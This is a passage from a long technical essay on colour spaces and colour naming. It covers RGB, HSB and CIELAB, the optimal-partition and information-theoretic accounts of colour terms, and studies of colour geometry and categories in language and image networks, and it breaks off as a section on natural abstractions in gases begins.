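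RGB and HSB differ in which colours count as alike. The table compares white, yellow (1, 1, 0 in RGB), a dark grey (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), a bright red (1, 0, 0), a dark red (0.2, 0, 0) and a dark green (0, 0.2, 0). For HSB, hue is the angle around a cylinder of radius 1, saturation is the distance from its axis and brightness is the height.

| Pair | Distance in RGB | Distance in HSB | Distance in CIELAB |
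|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow and dark grey | 0.94 | 1.17 | 111 |
| White and yellow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97 |
| White and dark grey | 1.04 | 0.60 | 57 |
| Dark red and dark green | 0.28 | 1.73 | 56 |
| Dark red and bright red | 0.80 | 0.80 | 92 |

Among white, yellow and grey, the closest pair in RGB is the most distant in HSB and CIELAB, and the most distant pair in RGB is the closest in the other two. The dark red is closer to the bright red in HSB, because they have the same hue and saturation, but closer to the dark green in CIELAB, because both are nearly black.

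CIELAB has the best claim of the three to measure similarity, because its designers fitted it to human judgements, but the fit is good only for small differences. Griffin and Mylonas doubt that large perceived differences are proportional to the number of just-noticeable steps between two colours, and cite a counterexample from another domain. People judge a half-regular pattern to be equally different from a random one and a perfectly regular one, although it is 5.4 just-noticeable steps from the first and 11.1 from the second. Newer colour-difference formulas fit the data better than CIELAB's straight-line distance, but they sometimes make the direct distance between two colours longer than a detour through a third, so strictly speaking they are not distances.

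### Dividing an irregular space

In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed that languages draw their basic colour words from eleven universal categories and add them in a fairly fixed order, starting with black, white and red. The World Color Survey later tested such claims on 110 unwritten languages by asking about 24 speakers of each to name 330 colour chips from the Munsell system, which spaces colours by perceived difference. The chips cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten neutral shades.

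One explanation of the resulting pattern was that categories form around a few colours that stand out for everyone, and a competing one was that linguistic convention sets the boundaries. Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, argue for a third, which the psychologist Kimberly Jameson and the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade had suggested: perceptual colour space is irregularly shaped, and naming systems divide it into groups of similar colours about as well as possible.

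Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, set out the measure. The similarity of two chips at a CIELAB distance d is exp(−0.001 d²), which is 1 for identical colours, 0.90 at 10 units and 0.08 at 50. The well-formedness W of a naming system is then

W = (sum of similarity over pairs with the same name) + (sum of 1 − similarity over pairs with different names).

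When two chips have a similarity above one half, which means they are less than about 26 units apart, the pair contributes more to W if they share a name. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* classifies this as correlation clustering, a family of methods that score a division pair by pair. Because the threshold is a fixed distance, multiplying all distances by the same number moves some pairs across it, so W doesn't have the scale invariance in Kleinberg's theorem.

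There are more than 10¹⁵⁶ ways to sort 330 chips into three categories, too many to check. Regier and colleagues started from a random division, moved one chip at a time to whichever category raised W most, and stopped when no move raised it further. They did this from 20 starting points for each number of categories from three to six and kept the best result for each. These artificial systems closely resembled those of some surveyed languages. Their W scores rose from 39,839 with three categories to 47,063 with six. The ceiling is 54,285, the number of pairs of chips.

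Other search methods give much the same answer. Jraissati and Douven found nearly identical divisions with a different optimiser, and a standard clustering algorithm that does not maximise W came within 0.2% of the best score for six categories. With three categories, though, they more often reached a solution with a yellow-green category in place of red, which scored only slightly lower. The shape of the space can therefore allow more than one good division, which would explain some of the variation between languages.

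The account fits larger vocabularies less well. Most industrialised societies have eleven basic colour terms, and Jraissati and Douven compared the best division into eleven categories with the names that French speakers use. The optimum has no red category. It splits the colours that French speakers call "rouge" between an orange and a dark purple, and it adds a cyan and a teal, for which French has no basic term. Jraissati and Douven conclude that other criteria begin to matter as naming systems grow.

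### Rotating the names

A naming system could score high because it gives neighbouring chips the same name, as any sensible system does, even if it doesn't match the particular shape of colour space. To separate these two explanations, Regier and colleagues shifted each language's system around the hue circle by some number of the 40 columns and computed W again. The shift preserves the sizes and neighbourhoods of the categories on the chart but moves their boundaries to other hues. If the chips lay on a perfectly round solid, shifting a system would not change the distances within and between its categories, so W would stay the same.

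The actual solid is irregular, with the most saturated reds and yellows sticking out and the blues and greens sinking in. Jraissati and Douven trace this to the eye's greater sensitivity in the range from red to green. For most of the surveyed languages, W was highest when the system was in its real position, so the position of the boundaries matters when distances are measured in CIELAB.

The test cannot show that CIELAB distances are the right ones, because a different colour space might favour other positions for the boundaries. For example, suppose the four corners of the 3 × 2 rectangle are four hues, in order around a circle. Shifting the left/right split by one place turns it into the top/bottom split. In the original coordinates, a language with one word for the left corners and another for the right scores higher before the shift than after it. Dividing the horizontal coordinate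 by 3 reverses this. The bumps also depend on the chips, since the survey used the most saturated chip available at each hue and lightness.

Colour names fit CIELAB better than they would fit an arbitrary space. This is still informative, because CIELAB was fitted to judgements of colour difference, not to names in 110 languages. But both kinds of data come from human observers, so the result connects one kind of human behaviour with another. By itself, it doesn't give us reason to expect the same categories in a learner without human eyes.

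*Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals* applies the rotation test to naming systems that arose in the laboratory. In 20 chains that began with random systems, each participant learned colour terms from the previous participant's answers. The final systems were closer to those in the World Color Survey when left in place than when shifted by 20 columns, halfway round the hue circle, so the chains had done more than make random labels more regular. However, the participants were adults who already knew the colour words of their own language, which could have influenced the chains.

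### Names as compression

Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues replace W with an account based on information theory. In *Efficient human-like semantic representations* (2018), a speaker sees a colour and chooses a word, and the listener uses the word to estimate the colour. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly blurred. For a chip at c, it is the distribution

m_c(y) ∝ exp(−‖y − c‖² / 2σ²),

a round bell curve in CIELAB whose width σ is the same everywhere. If M is the speaker's meaning, W the word and Y the colour itself, an efficient naming system minimises

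I(M; W) − β I(W; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, and the second is how much the words tell a listener. The number β sets the exchange rate between them. At a low β a single word for everything is best, and as β rises, the best system splits into more categories. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the naming systems of the surveyed languages lie close to the theoretical limit, and that varying β alone reproduces much of the difference between languages.

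Mutual information does not change under any re-encoding of the colours, so the trade-off itself has no preferred axes. The choice of coordinates matters only through the blur. Two colours 2σ apart are equally easy to confuse wherever they lie in CIELAB (an ideal observer would mistake one for the other 16% of the time), whereas blur that was round in RGB would make different pairs confusable. The coordinates need not be arbitrary, because we can measure which colours people confuse, but they do describe the observer. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need*, a later paper from the same group, finds that perception alone does not account for naming, which also depends on how often people need to talk about particular colours.

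Griffin and Mylonas reverse the procedure and compute distances from the names. They collected 20,000 names for 600 colours from 1,000 English speakers online and treated two colours as close if people name them alike. If P and Q are the distributions of names for two colours, one version of the distance is

arccos Σ √(P(name) Q(name)).

Suppose that people call one colour blue 90% of the time and green 10%, use each name half the time for a second colour, and call a third blue 10% of the time and green 90%. The distance from the second colour to each of the others is 0.46, and the distance between the first and third is 0.93. These distances are the same in RGB, CIELAB or any other coordinates, because they depend only on how often people use each name for each colour. The length of a path through colour space, built up from such steps, is also the same in any coordinates.

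This geometry is therefore the same under every re-encoding, but only because it is built from one language's colour names. Griffin and Mylonas find that it differs clearly from geometries based on telling colours apart, and estimate that 27 distinct regions fit inside the RGB cube. Speakers of another language would produce a different geometry. *Colour in Translation Data Models and Benchmarking for Cross Linguistic Colour Naming* reports 47 indispensable colour names in American English, 32 in British English, 32 in Greek, 27 in French and 7 among the Himba of southern Africa.

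Names may also influence judgements of similarity. *Why GRUE?* recounts an experiment by Kay and Willett Kempton with three chips, A, B and C. B is perceptually closer to C than to A, but the English boundary between green and blue falls between B and C. English speakers judged B to be more similar to A. If this is common, a similarity space built from people's ratings may already contain some of the categories it is meant to explain. CIELAB is less exposed to this problem because it approximates how people discriminate small differences in colour.

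### Do shared eyes explain shared names?

Jameson disputes the universalist view that the same colours stand out for everyone because all people have the same visual system. The usual version relies on the physiologist Ewald Hering's three opposed pairs: black and white, red and green, and yellow and blue. On this view, the pairs are the axes of a privileged basis set by the senses. People experience a pure red, yellow, green and blue at the ends of two of these axes, and name their colour categories after them.

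Measurements of pure hues do not fit this well. Jameson's *Where in the World Color Survey is the Support for the Hering Primaries* reports an experiment in which 97 observers chose the wavelength that looked purely green. Their choices had a standard deviation of 13 nanometres, but a single observer's repeated choices varied by only 1.6 nanometres, so observers differed consistently from one another. Someone whose pure yellow is redder than average is no more likely to choose a redder blue, and some people choose as the best orange a colour that others choose as the best red. In CIELAB, the average pure hues lie off the a* and b* axes. Early visual processing also has opposed axes, but they run from red to blue-green and from greenish yellow to violet.

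In *Culture and Cognition* (2005), Jameson adds that people can share colour names without sharing perceptions. About 2% of men have only two of the three cone pigments and confuse some reds with blue-greens when they see the colours in isolation, but they judge the similarity of colour words much as other people do. About half of a sample of people blind from birth arranged colour words in roughly the same way, and they can only have learned this arrangement from language. Jameson concludes that shared names come both from perception and from shared, culturally shaped ways of organising and communicating about colour.

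This is a strong case against the Hering axes as the source of colour categories, but it is weaker against Regier and colleagues, whose measure, W, depends only on the distances between colours. Rotating CIELAB would change every a* and b* value but not W. Jameson acknowledges that Regier and colleagues' 2007 proposal departs from the standard view. The evidence from colour-blind and blind people shows that an individual can adopt a naming system already settled by the majority of the community, who have ordinary vision. It does not show how a community arrives at its names in the first place.

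Macaques have cones much like ours but no words for colours, so comparing them with people can help separate the effects of vision from those of language. In *The Origin of Color Categories* (2025), Garside and colleagues had macaques match colours to a sample, as people had done in earlier experiments, and looked for categories in the pattern of errors. They also used simulations to test whether unnoticed distortions of the colour space could produce the same pattern. They found categories shared among people but not among the macaques, although one monkey seemed to have a category of its own. The experiment involved only a few animals, but it suggests that similar cones are not enough to produce shared categories, and that language or some other human ability contributes.

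### Are hue, saturation and brightness real axes?

People can easily attend to the size of a patch and ignore its brightness, but find it much harder to attend to its brightness and ignore its saturation. Psychologists call size and brightness separable dimensions, and brightness and saturation integral ones. Straight-line distance usually best predicts how similar people find stimuli with integral dimensions. Rotating the axes does not change these distances, so many researchers have inferred that any set of axes is as good as another. There is some evidence of privileged axes even for integral dimensions, but the psychologist Deborah Kemler Nelson attributes it to a later, analytic stage of processing.

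Jones and Goldstone, in *The Structure of Integral Dimensions* (2013), ask whether even angles mean anything in colour space. They compare two models of the space, a sheet of metal and a sheet of rubber. Two lines drawn on the metal meet at a definite angle, but stretching the rubber can change the angle between lines drawn on it to almost anything, preserving only the neighbourhood of each point. On the ladder, the metal model permits rotation and uniform scaling, while the rubber model permits every continuous re-encoding.

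Earlier experiments had shown that people who learn to sort colours along one dimension also learn a second, complementary dimension. On the metal model, this should be the dimension perpendicular to the first. The rubber model has no perpendicular dimensions, so the second dimension should be the one uncorrelated with the first among the colours people saw. These predictions are the same for colours arranged in a circle, so Jones and Goldstone trained people on colours arranged in an ellipse, where the uncorrelated dimension is 60 degrees from the first.

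In the first experiment, 63 students sorted purplish-blue patches that varied in brightness and saturation. After 240 trials with feedback, they learned a new pair of categories. Those whose new dimension was perpendicular to the old one sorted 81.3% correctly, compared with 74.6% for those whose new dimension was uncorrelated with it. In a second experiment, 20 students sorted morphed faces, and the corresponding scores were 79.8% and 76.1%. A control group in the first experiment also scored 81.3%, which neither hypothesis predicts. Jones and Goldstone suspected that people also learn the direction in which the stimuli vary most. In a third experiment with 40 students, such a direction tilted the boundaries people drew by 11 to 14 degrees towards the predicted side. The rubber model has no direction of greatest variation, because it has no distances to compare.

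These results favour the metal model, but the differences between the groups are modest, and the second experiment had only four to six people in each condition. The angles also depend on the scale chosen beforehand. For the first experiment, Jones and Goldstone counted one Munsell unit of brightness as equal to two of saturation. If that ratio were wrong by a factor of about 1.7, two diagonal directions that seem perpendicular would be 60 degrees apart. The better transfer in the perpendicular condition is some evidence that the ratio is roughly right, but it can hardly determine the ratio precisely.

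The experiments also don't single out hue, saturation and brightness as axes, because a right angle stays a right angle however the space is rotated. They give some support to the claim that colour perception has a definite geometry, but the claim that people perceive colours as hue, saturation and brightness needs separate evidence.

### Convex regions and grue

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposes that a concept is natural only if it corresponds to a convex region of a similarity space, meaning that every point on the straight line between two members is also a member. If a certain blue-green and a certain violet-blue are both blue, every colour directly between them should be blue. This criterion depends on the geometry of the space but not on the choice of axes.

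Categories built around prototypes satisfy this automatically. If each colour belongs with the nearest prototype by straight-line distance, then x belongs with p and not q whenever

2(q − p)·x < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖².

This describes one side of a flat boundary. Making one such cut for each rival prototype leaves the category of p, and cutting a convex region along a flat boundary leaves a convex region.

Invertible linear maps and shifts of the origin preserve convexity because they keep straight lines straight. This makes convexity more robust than clusters, which can change with the units, but a nonlinear re-encoding can destroy it. Griffin and Mylonas report that lines of constant perceived hue are typically curved in the space of cone responses. A region can therefore be convex in one standard colour space but not in another.

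Goodman's predicate "grue" challenges any such criterion. In *What Are Natural Concepts?*, Douven and Gärdenfors define it as applying to green things examined before a future time t and to blue things not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, yet we expect the next ones to be green. Linguists also use "grue" for a category covering both green and blue, as in *Why GRUE?*, but that category is an ordinary region of colour space.

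Suppose h is a hue scale on which things are green below 0.5 and blue from 0.5 upwards, and τ is the time of examination, measured in years from t. A thing at h = 0, τ = −2 is grue because it is green and examined before t. A thing at h = 1, τ = 1 is grue because it is blue and examined after t. The point h = 0.6, τ = −0.2 lies on the line between them, but a thing there is not grue, because it is blue and examined before t. Grue is therefore not convex and fails the criterion, while green, which includes everything with h below 0.5, passes.

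We can define a new hue scale h′ that equals h before t and 1 − h afterwards. This is reversible because we can still use τ to tell when to undo the flip. Apart from things exactly on the boundary, grue now includes everything with h′ below 0.5, whenever it is examined, so it is convex. Green now consists of the early things with h′ below 0.5 and the late things with h′ above 0.5, so it is not convex. Re-encoding the tiles did the same to "striped" by reversing the pattern coordinate for large tiles only.

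A defender of the criterion can point out that h′ is discontinuous at time t, since two nearly identical greens examined just before and just after t end up far from each other. No continuous, reversible map of the plane of h and τ can make grue convex, because its two parts touch at most at a single point. Continuity is therefore enough to distinguish green from grue, without a fixed geometry.

But this only helps once we know which space is continuous. Someone who had always used h′ would say that h is the discontinuous one. To decide between them, we need evidence from outside the coordinates, which the observer provides. The formulas for the cone responses do not depend on the date, and people's ratings of how similar two colours are show no jump at a particular time. Goodman could answer that calling the cones unchanged already assumes our way of describing them. That may be right as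 a point of logic, but we can still explain why ordinary hue is privileged for people by how their eyes and their judgements of similarity work.

### Natural, or economical for a mind?

Convexity excludes grue but admits far too much else. One can slice colour space into convex regions in endlessly many ways, and no language uses most of them. Douven and Gärdenfors therefore require more. Natural concepts, on their account, are the regions of an optimally designed similarity space, and they list five criteria for a good design:

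- The system should not overload memory.
- Its concepts should be informative, covering the domain well and about equally.
- Each concept should have a prototype that represents its members well.
- The prototypes of different concepts should be easy to tell apart.
- People should be able to learn the concepts, ideally from a few examples.

The criteria conflict because having fewer concepts saves memory but conveys less information. The right balance depends on what people need to do. Carpenters, unlike most people, have reason to distinguish several kinds of hammer.

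Douven and Gärdenfors take an early example of this approach from speech. In 1972, Johan Liljencrants and Björn Lindblom placed vowels in a space of three acoustic frequencies and computed the sets whose vowels were as far apart as possible. These sets predicted the vowels of real languages very well for three to six vowels, but had more errors for larger numbers. The measure that Regier and colleagues applied to colour had similar success up to six categories and failed at eleven. More categories can be arranged in more ways, so a single criterion may predict small systems well and large ones poorly in any domain.

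Scholz and Vosgerau objected in 2025 that optimal design measures how economical a set of concepts is for a mind, not whether the concepts are natural. The five criteria support this objection, since they concern the user's memory, learning and risk of confusion. Douven and Gärdenfors would probably accept much of this description. They count a concept as natural if it could plausibly figure in human thinking, and they deny that the best-designed systems reflect a fundamental blueprint of the world.

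The objection matters more for anyone using colour names as evidence for natural abstractions, which a wide variety of learning systems should reach. Economy could still produce agreement between different minds if they also agreed about which things are similar. For people, much of that agreement comes from having the same three kinds of cone. A creature with other pigments would judge different surfaces to be alike, so the same five criteria would give it different colour categories.

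## Colour in trained networks

Networks let researchers study colour in learners very unlike people, since a language model has no cones and an image network receives only the numbers that a camera recorded. They have looked for both human-like colour geometry and human-like colour categories. A network has the geometry if colours that people find similar are close together in its representation. It has the categories if it treats hues within a range alike and the borders between ranges fall roughly where people put them. These need separate evidence because a network could represent hues as a smooth circle with the right geometry but no borders, or have the right borders but place orange closer to blue than to red.

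### Comparing distances instead of coordinates

The usual test of geometry compares the relations between colours rather than their coordinates. The analyst picks n colours, finds the network's vector for each, and computes the distance or similarity between every pair, which gives n(n − 1)/2 numbers. The analyst then correlates these with the same pairs' distances in a human space, such as CIELAB or a table of people's similarity ratings, usually by rank. One rank correlation, Kendall's τ, is the share of comparisons between colour pairs that the two lists order the same way minus the share that they order oppositely.

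The result can depend heavily on the colour space. RGB and CIELAB rank the distances between white, yellow and dark grey in opposite orders, so τ between them is −1 for these colours, while τ between HSB and CIELAB is +1.

Rotating a representation leaves every distance between colours unchanged, so it cannot affect the correlation. A high correlation is therefore evidence that two networks share a geometry, but not that they share axes. One network might have a single neuron for lightness while another spreads lightness over a thousand neurons, and their distances could still correlate perfectly.

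### Colour words in text-only models

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) applied this method to models trained only on text. They took the names that 51 American English speakers had given to the 330 Munsell chips and kept the 18 most common. They placed each word in the human space at the average CIELAB position of the chips with that name. They calculated its vector in the model by averaging over sentences such as "the skirt is red" and "i have a red skirt", using the same sentences for every colour.

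The best layer of BERT, a widely used language model, reached τ = 0.24 with these sentences and 0.26 with random sentences from the web. At 0.26, the model and CIELAB agree on about 63% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The correlations were no longer significant when Abdou and colleagues shuffled the colours. (They measured similarity in the models by Pearson correlation, which subtracts the average coordinate from each vector. This gives a special role to the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so their scores are very nearly, but not entirely, blind to rotation.)

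Much simpler methods did almost as well. FastText, which assigns each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and counts of the words within three places of a colour term scored 0.17. The gap on this measure is small, and BERT's figure is the best of many layers, although Abdou and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes the colour space markedly better than such methods. A good part of the geometry seems to be present in the patterns of words that occur near colour terms.

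They also fitted a linear map from the models' vectors to CIELAB. It explained more of the variance than a map fitted to shuffled colours, by 0.70 to 0.78 depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the vector for each chip was a weighted average of the vectors of the names people gave it, and there were only 18 names in total. Kornblith and colleagues' theorem implies that some linear map can send 18 linearly independent vectors to any 18 points. Even random word vectors could therefore do well, because the weights already contain the human naming data. Shuffling the chips' colours does not control for this, since it also breaks the link between names and colours. The narrow range of the scores, with word counts at 0.70 to 0.72, fits this explanation.

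### Colours that occur together

Huh and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compare text with images. They use pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

If two colours each make up 10% of the pixels and form 4% of neighbouring pairs, where chance would give 1%, their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.39. Huh and colleagues computed one colour layout from co-occurrence in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and others from two language models. After they rotated, scaled and flipped the layouts to fit the perceptual colour space CIELAB, all the layouts roughly resembled it.

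PMI is the same in every coordinate system, like the geometry that Griffin and Mylonas built from colour names. But the published comparison is a row of plots made after a fitting step that removes any difference in axes. The accompanying mathematical argument that different kinds of observation should lead to the same layout also assumes that each observation loses no information. A camera does lose information, because it reduces the spectrum at each point to three numbers.

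### Alignment without labels

Correlating distances requires knowing which colour in one space corresponds to which in the other. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues avoid this requirement in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023). They used ratings of how different 93 colours look from one another, given by 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness. They also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate every pair on the same scale from 0 to 7, giving the colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for RGB values.

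Their method looks for a matching of the colours that preserves distances as well as possible. If D and D′ are the two tables of distances, and Γᵢₖ is the weight with which colour i in one table corresponds to colour k in the other, it minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

over all i, j, k and l. The labels come in only at the end, to count how many of the 93 colours the method matched with themselves. Chance would give about 1%.

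| Compared with people with typical colour vision | Rank correlation of distances | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

For CIELAB, Kawakita and colleagues used a newer difference formula instead of the straight-line distance. GPT-4 and CIELAB have similar correlations, but only GPT-4 can be matched colour by colour. GPT-4 did nearly as well when given coloured patches instead of hex codes, so it was not simply computing a standard colour distance from the codes.

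The matching rate depends on how irregular the shape is. The corners of two identical 3 × 2 rectangles can be matched in four ways that preserve all the distances: the correct way, and three others that swap left with right, top with bottom, or both. Those three match no corner with itself, so the method could score 0% on a perfect copy. Colour space is less symmetrical than a rectangle, but a small distortion could still lead the search to a wrong solution. This may partly explain why CIELAB has a lower matching rate than GPT-3.5 even though it correlates better with people. A low rate is therefore poor evidence that two geometries differ greatly, but a rate of 91.4% would be very hard to reach by accident.

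The similarity between GPT-4's colour ratings and people's could still come from shared vocabulary. Kay and Kempton's experiment with colour chips suggested that a boundary between colour names can influence how different two colours seem, and a model trained on English might reproduce this effect in its ratings. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that their participants came from an English-speaking region and that the models probably learned mostly from English. They also tested only the models' answers, so their result doesn't show whether GPT-4's internal vectors have this geometry.

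### Borders in an object-recognition network

None of these results shows that a network has colour categories. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, De Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) looked for them in ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced the network's last layer with a new colour classifier and left the rest unchanged. They trained each colour class on images of words in a narrow band of hues, then presented hues from the whole colour circle and recorded which class the network assigned to each.

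The important step was to move the bands, because the borders between classes should move with them if the network represents hue smoothly, but stay in place if it has categories. De Vries and colleagues trained 900 classifiers, with four to nine classes and 150 band positions for each number of classes. They found about seven places on the hue circle where borders kept appearing, though the borders were not perfectly fixed. In a test of how far one result had to shift to fit another, the distribution of shifts overlapped by 74% with that of a network trained directly on seven colour categories, and by 48% with that of a simulation in which the borders moved freely. The distribution differed significantly from both.

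Ten people, including two of the study's authors, did a similar task, matching a colour to one of seven disks. The borders between their colour categories were also fairly stable, and as in the network, the categories were narrow between red and yellow and broadest in green. An independent search for the seven borders that made new colour classes quickest to learn found nearly the same ones in the network, except between green and turquoise.

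It is less clear where these categories come from. When de Vries and colleagues trained the same kind of network to tell natural from man-made scenes in ImageNet pictures, it had some fixed borders, but they did not divide the hue circle as people do, so the task matters as well as the pictures. The distribution of colours probably matters too, because k-means applied to the colours in ImageNet partly accounts for the borders. No one gave the network colour names, so it provides better evidence than any language model can that human-like categories do not require words for colours. This fits poorly with the result from the macaques, which had human-like cones but did not share human categories.

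The choice of hue circle can influence the result, although relabelling the colours does not move a border. De Vries and colleagues used fully saturated, fully bright hues from HSV (also called HSB), which run along the edges of the RGB cube. This path turns a corner at red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta, and perceived brightness varies along it. Adding random variation in luminance left the borders in similar places. Hues taken from a single plane of RGB space, which avoids the cube's corners, also gave categories, though noisier ones. The scene network provides a further check, because it was given the same hue circle and did not divide it in the same way.

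### Names that models invent

*Evolution and compression in LLMs* (Imel and Zaslavsky, 2025) tested naming directly by giving 39 language models the 330 chips as RGB triples in text and asking for one of 14 English colour words. Gemini 2.0 and the largest Gemma 3 model came close to English speakers' naming, but many models did not, including some very large ones. Larger models and those with instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests, generally did better. Showing larger models a coloured square instead of the numbers did not improve their naming and sometimes made it worse.

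Imel and Zaslavsky then rewrote the same colours in CIELAB coordinates for the four best models. The prompt contained the same information, but the models' categories became noisy and no longer followed the English boundaries. They interpret this as a difference between how models and people represent colour. A simpler explanation is that the models had learned to interpret RGB triples, which are common on the web, but not CIELAB ones. A person would also struggle to name a colour from its CIELAB coordinates. Under either explanation, the models' colour naming depends on RGB, a basis that engineers chose for screens.

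Since a model can copy English colour names from its training text, Imel and Zaslavsky also had four large models pass on invented vocabularies, as the human chains described earlier had done. The procedure for each chain was as follows:

- The model receives random pairs of colours and nonsense words such as "Tovo", six pairs for every word in the vocabulary. The prompt gives each colour as three numbers called "features" and does not mention colour.
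- It then labels all 330 chips, one at a time.
- A random sample of these labels, again six per word, becomes the examples for the next generation.
- This continues for up to 13 generations.

The systems approached the theoretical limit of efficient compression after about four generations and came to resemble the naming systems of the World Color Survey. Gemini 2.0 produced systems across the whole range of complexity found in human languages, while Gemma, Llama and Qwen converged on simpler ones. Imel and Zaslavsky also applied the rotation test and found that shifting Gemini's final systems around the hue circle made them significantly less efficient and less like those of human languages. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

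Imel and Zaslavsky take this as evidence of a bias towards efficient categories that goes beyond imitating the training data. The invented words rule out plain copying of English labels, but the models may still have recognised the triples as colours and used what they already knew about them. Their further experiment makes this explanation more likely. They asked Gemini to name circles that varied in size and in the angle of a spoke. Compact categories emerged when Gemini received pictures, but it had difficulty when it received pairs of numbers, and they suggest that no text online would have taught it what such numbers look like. If the bias worked on any list of features, the unfamiliar numbers should have been enough.

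Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, used neural networks that were not language models. These networks developed efficient, human-like colour naming systems only when they both passed names on to new learners and used them to communicate. For Gemini, a language model, passing names on was enough. The two set-ups differ in many ways, but this contrast is what one would expect if a language model starts with knowledge of how humans name colours.

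### The colour space behind each score

| Study | Form of the colours given to the network | Space used for the score | Repeated in another space? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdou and colleagues | Words in sentences | CIELAB | No |
| Huh and colleagues | Pixels; words | CIELAB | No |
| Kawakita and colleagues | Hex codes; patches | Human ratings | CIELAB and RGB served as rival models |
| De Vries and colleagues | Coloured words in images | HSV hue circle | Yes, on a plane of RGB, with noisier results |
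| Imel and Zaslavsky | RGB triples; patches | CIELAB | Not the score; CIELAB inputs made English naming worse |

Three of the five studies rely on CIELAB alone for their score. This is reasonable for testing whether networks resemble people, but less suitable for showing that colour has a structure of its own, because a network that found some other structure in the light would get a low score. Imel and Zaslavsky's measure of efficiency has the same limitation, because its blur is equal in all directions in CIELAB. The models had named colours poorly from CIELAB inputs, so Imel and Zaslavsky did not run the chains with those inputs.

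### The world or the eye

All of these networks learned from material that human colour vision had already shaped. People wrote the text, and they mostly mention differences they can see. Camera sensors roughly imitate the three cone classes so that pictures look right to people. People also chose the photographs in ImageNet and decided which objects should have separate labels. Sometimes the experimenters set the similarities between colours directly. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, two shades of blue shared 22.8% of their active input neurons by design, while blue and green shared 5%.

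Kawakita and colleagues' data hint at how strong this influence is. GPT-4's colours matched those of people with typical vision almost perfectly, but its matching rate with colour-blind people was 1.08%, which is chance. Both groups live among the same surfaces and lights, so GPT-4 acquired a colour geometry specific to the majority's vision. People with three working cone classes may simply receive more information about surfaces, in which case any learner with good data would end up closer to them. But a bird with four receptor types receives even more, and nobody has tested whether GPT-4's colours resemble a bird's.

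De Vries and colleagues suggest training networks on pictures from different cultures to see whether the networks' colour categories match those of each culture. This would vary the objects pictured, but the cameras would still have human-like sensors. The sensors would also have to vary to separate the influence of the world from that of the human eye.

Hyperspectral images make this possible, because they record the power at many wavelengths for every pixel. An experimenter could pass the same scenes through several simulated eyes: one with human cones, one with the two cone classes of a colour-blind person, one with a bird's four receptors, and some with randomly chosen sensitivities. The experimenter would train identical networks on each version, using a task that needs no human labels, such as predicting one part of a scene from another. Because the eyes have no colour coordinates in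 common, the comparison would have to be of how the networks group physical surfaces, such as leaves, soils and fruits. A grouping that stayed the same whatever the sensors would come from the world, whereas one that changed with them would come at least partly from the eye.

Two further conditions would make the result easier to interpret. The first keeps the human eye but swaps the spectra of different materials, so that leaves might reflect light as clay does. Groupings that depend on the world should then change. The second applies an invertible linear map to the three human channels before training. The map changes the basis but preserves the information, so any difference it makes must come from the architecture or the training procedure. Some pairs of surfaces will look identical to one eye and different to another, and training cannot restore a distinction that the sensors have discarded.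 The informative pairs are those that every eye can tell apart, because a network can group those surfaces together or separately.

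## The pressure of a gas and the theory of natural latents

People disagree about which numbers best describe colour, but they largely agree about which best describe a gas. A litre of air at room temperature contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete description would give three numbers for the position of each and three for its velocity. Someone who wants to know how hard the air will push on a piston in an hour needs only its pressure, volume and temperature. Wentworth often uses these three as an example of a natural abstraction, and in the theory of natural latents he tries to define what makes them natural. The theory does not use distances, so it avoids the main difficulty with clusters and colour spaces. But it requires the world to be divided into parts, and some changes of coordinates alter those parts.

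### What a gas preserves

If we misjudge a molecule's direction very slightly, the error grows with every collision, and soon we can't use our measurement to predict where the molecule is. But collisions don't change the total energy or the number of molecules, and the walls keep the volume constant. These few quantities therefore contain almost all the information in the present state of an isolated gas about its state much later. Pressure and temperature follow from them. An ideal gas obeys PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant, so if we know N, we can calculate pressure, volume or temperature from the other two.

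Different parts of the gas share the same quantities. A cubic millimetre of air holds about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ molecules. Estimating the temperature from the kinetic energy of N molecules gives a typical relative error of √(2/(3N)), which here is about 5 parts in a billion, or less than two millionths of a degree. Measuring any cubic millimetre therefore gives the temperature of all the others. A single molecule is not enough, because the typical error would be about 82%.

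Wentworth points out that what the parts have in common changes with the physical arrangement:

| Arrangement | Parts | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated gas | Its states at well-separated times | Average energy |
| Gas that exchanges heat and molecules with its surroundings | Separated chunks at one time | Temperature, pressure and density (any two suffice) |
| Two gases pushing on opposite sides of a piston | The two gases | Pressure |
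| Two gases in thermal contact | The two gases | Temperature |
| Gas cooled until it is a rigid solid | Pieces of the solid | Position and orientation |

### Mediation and redundancy

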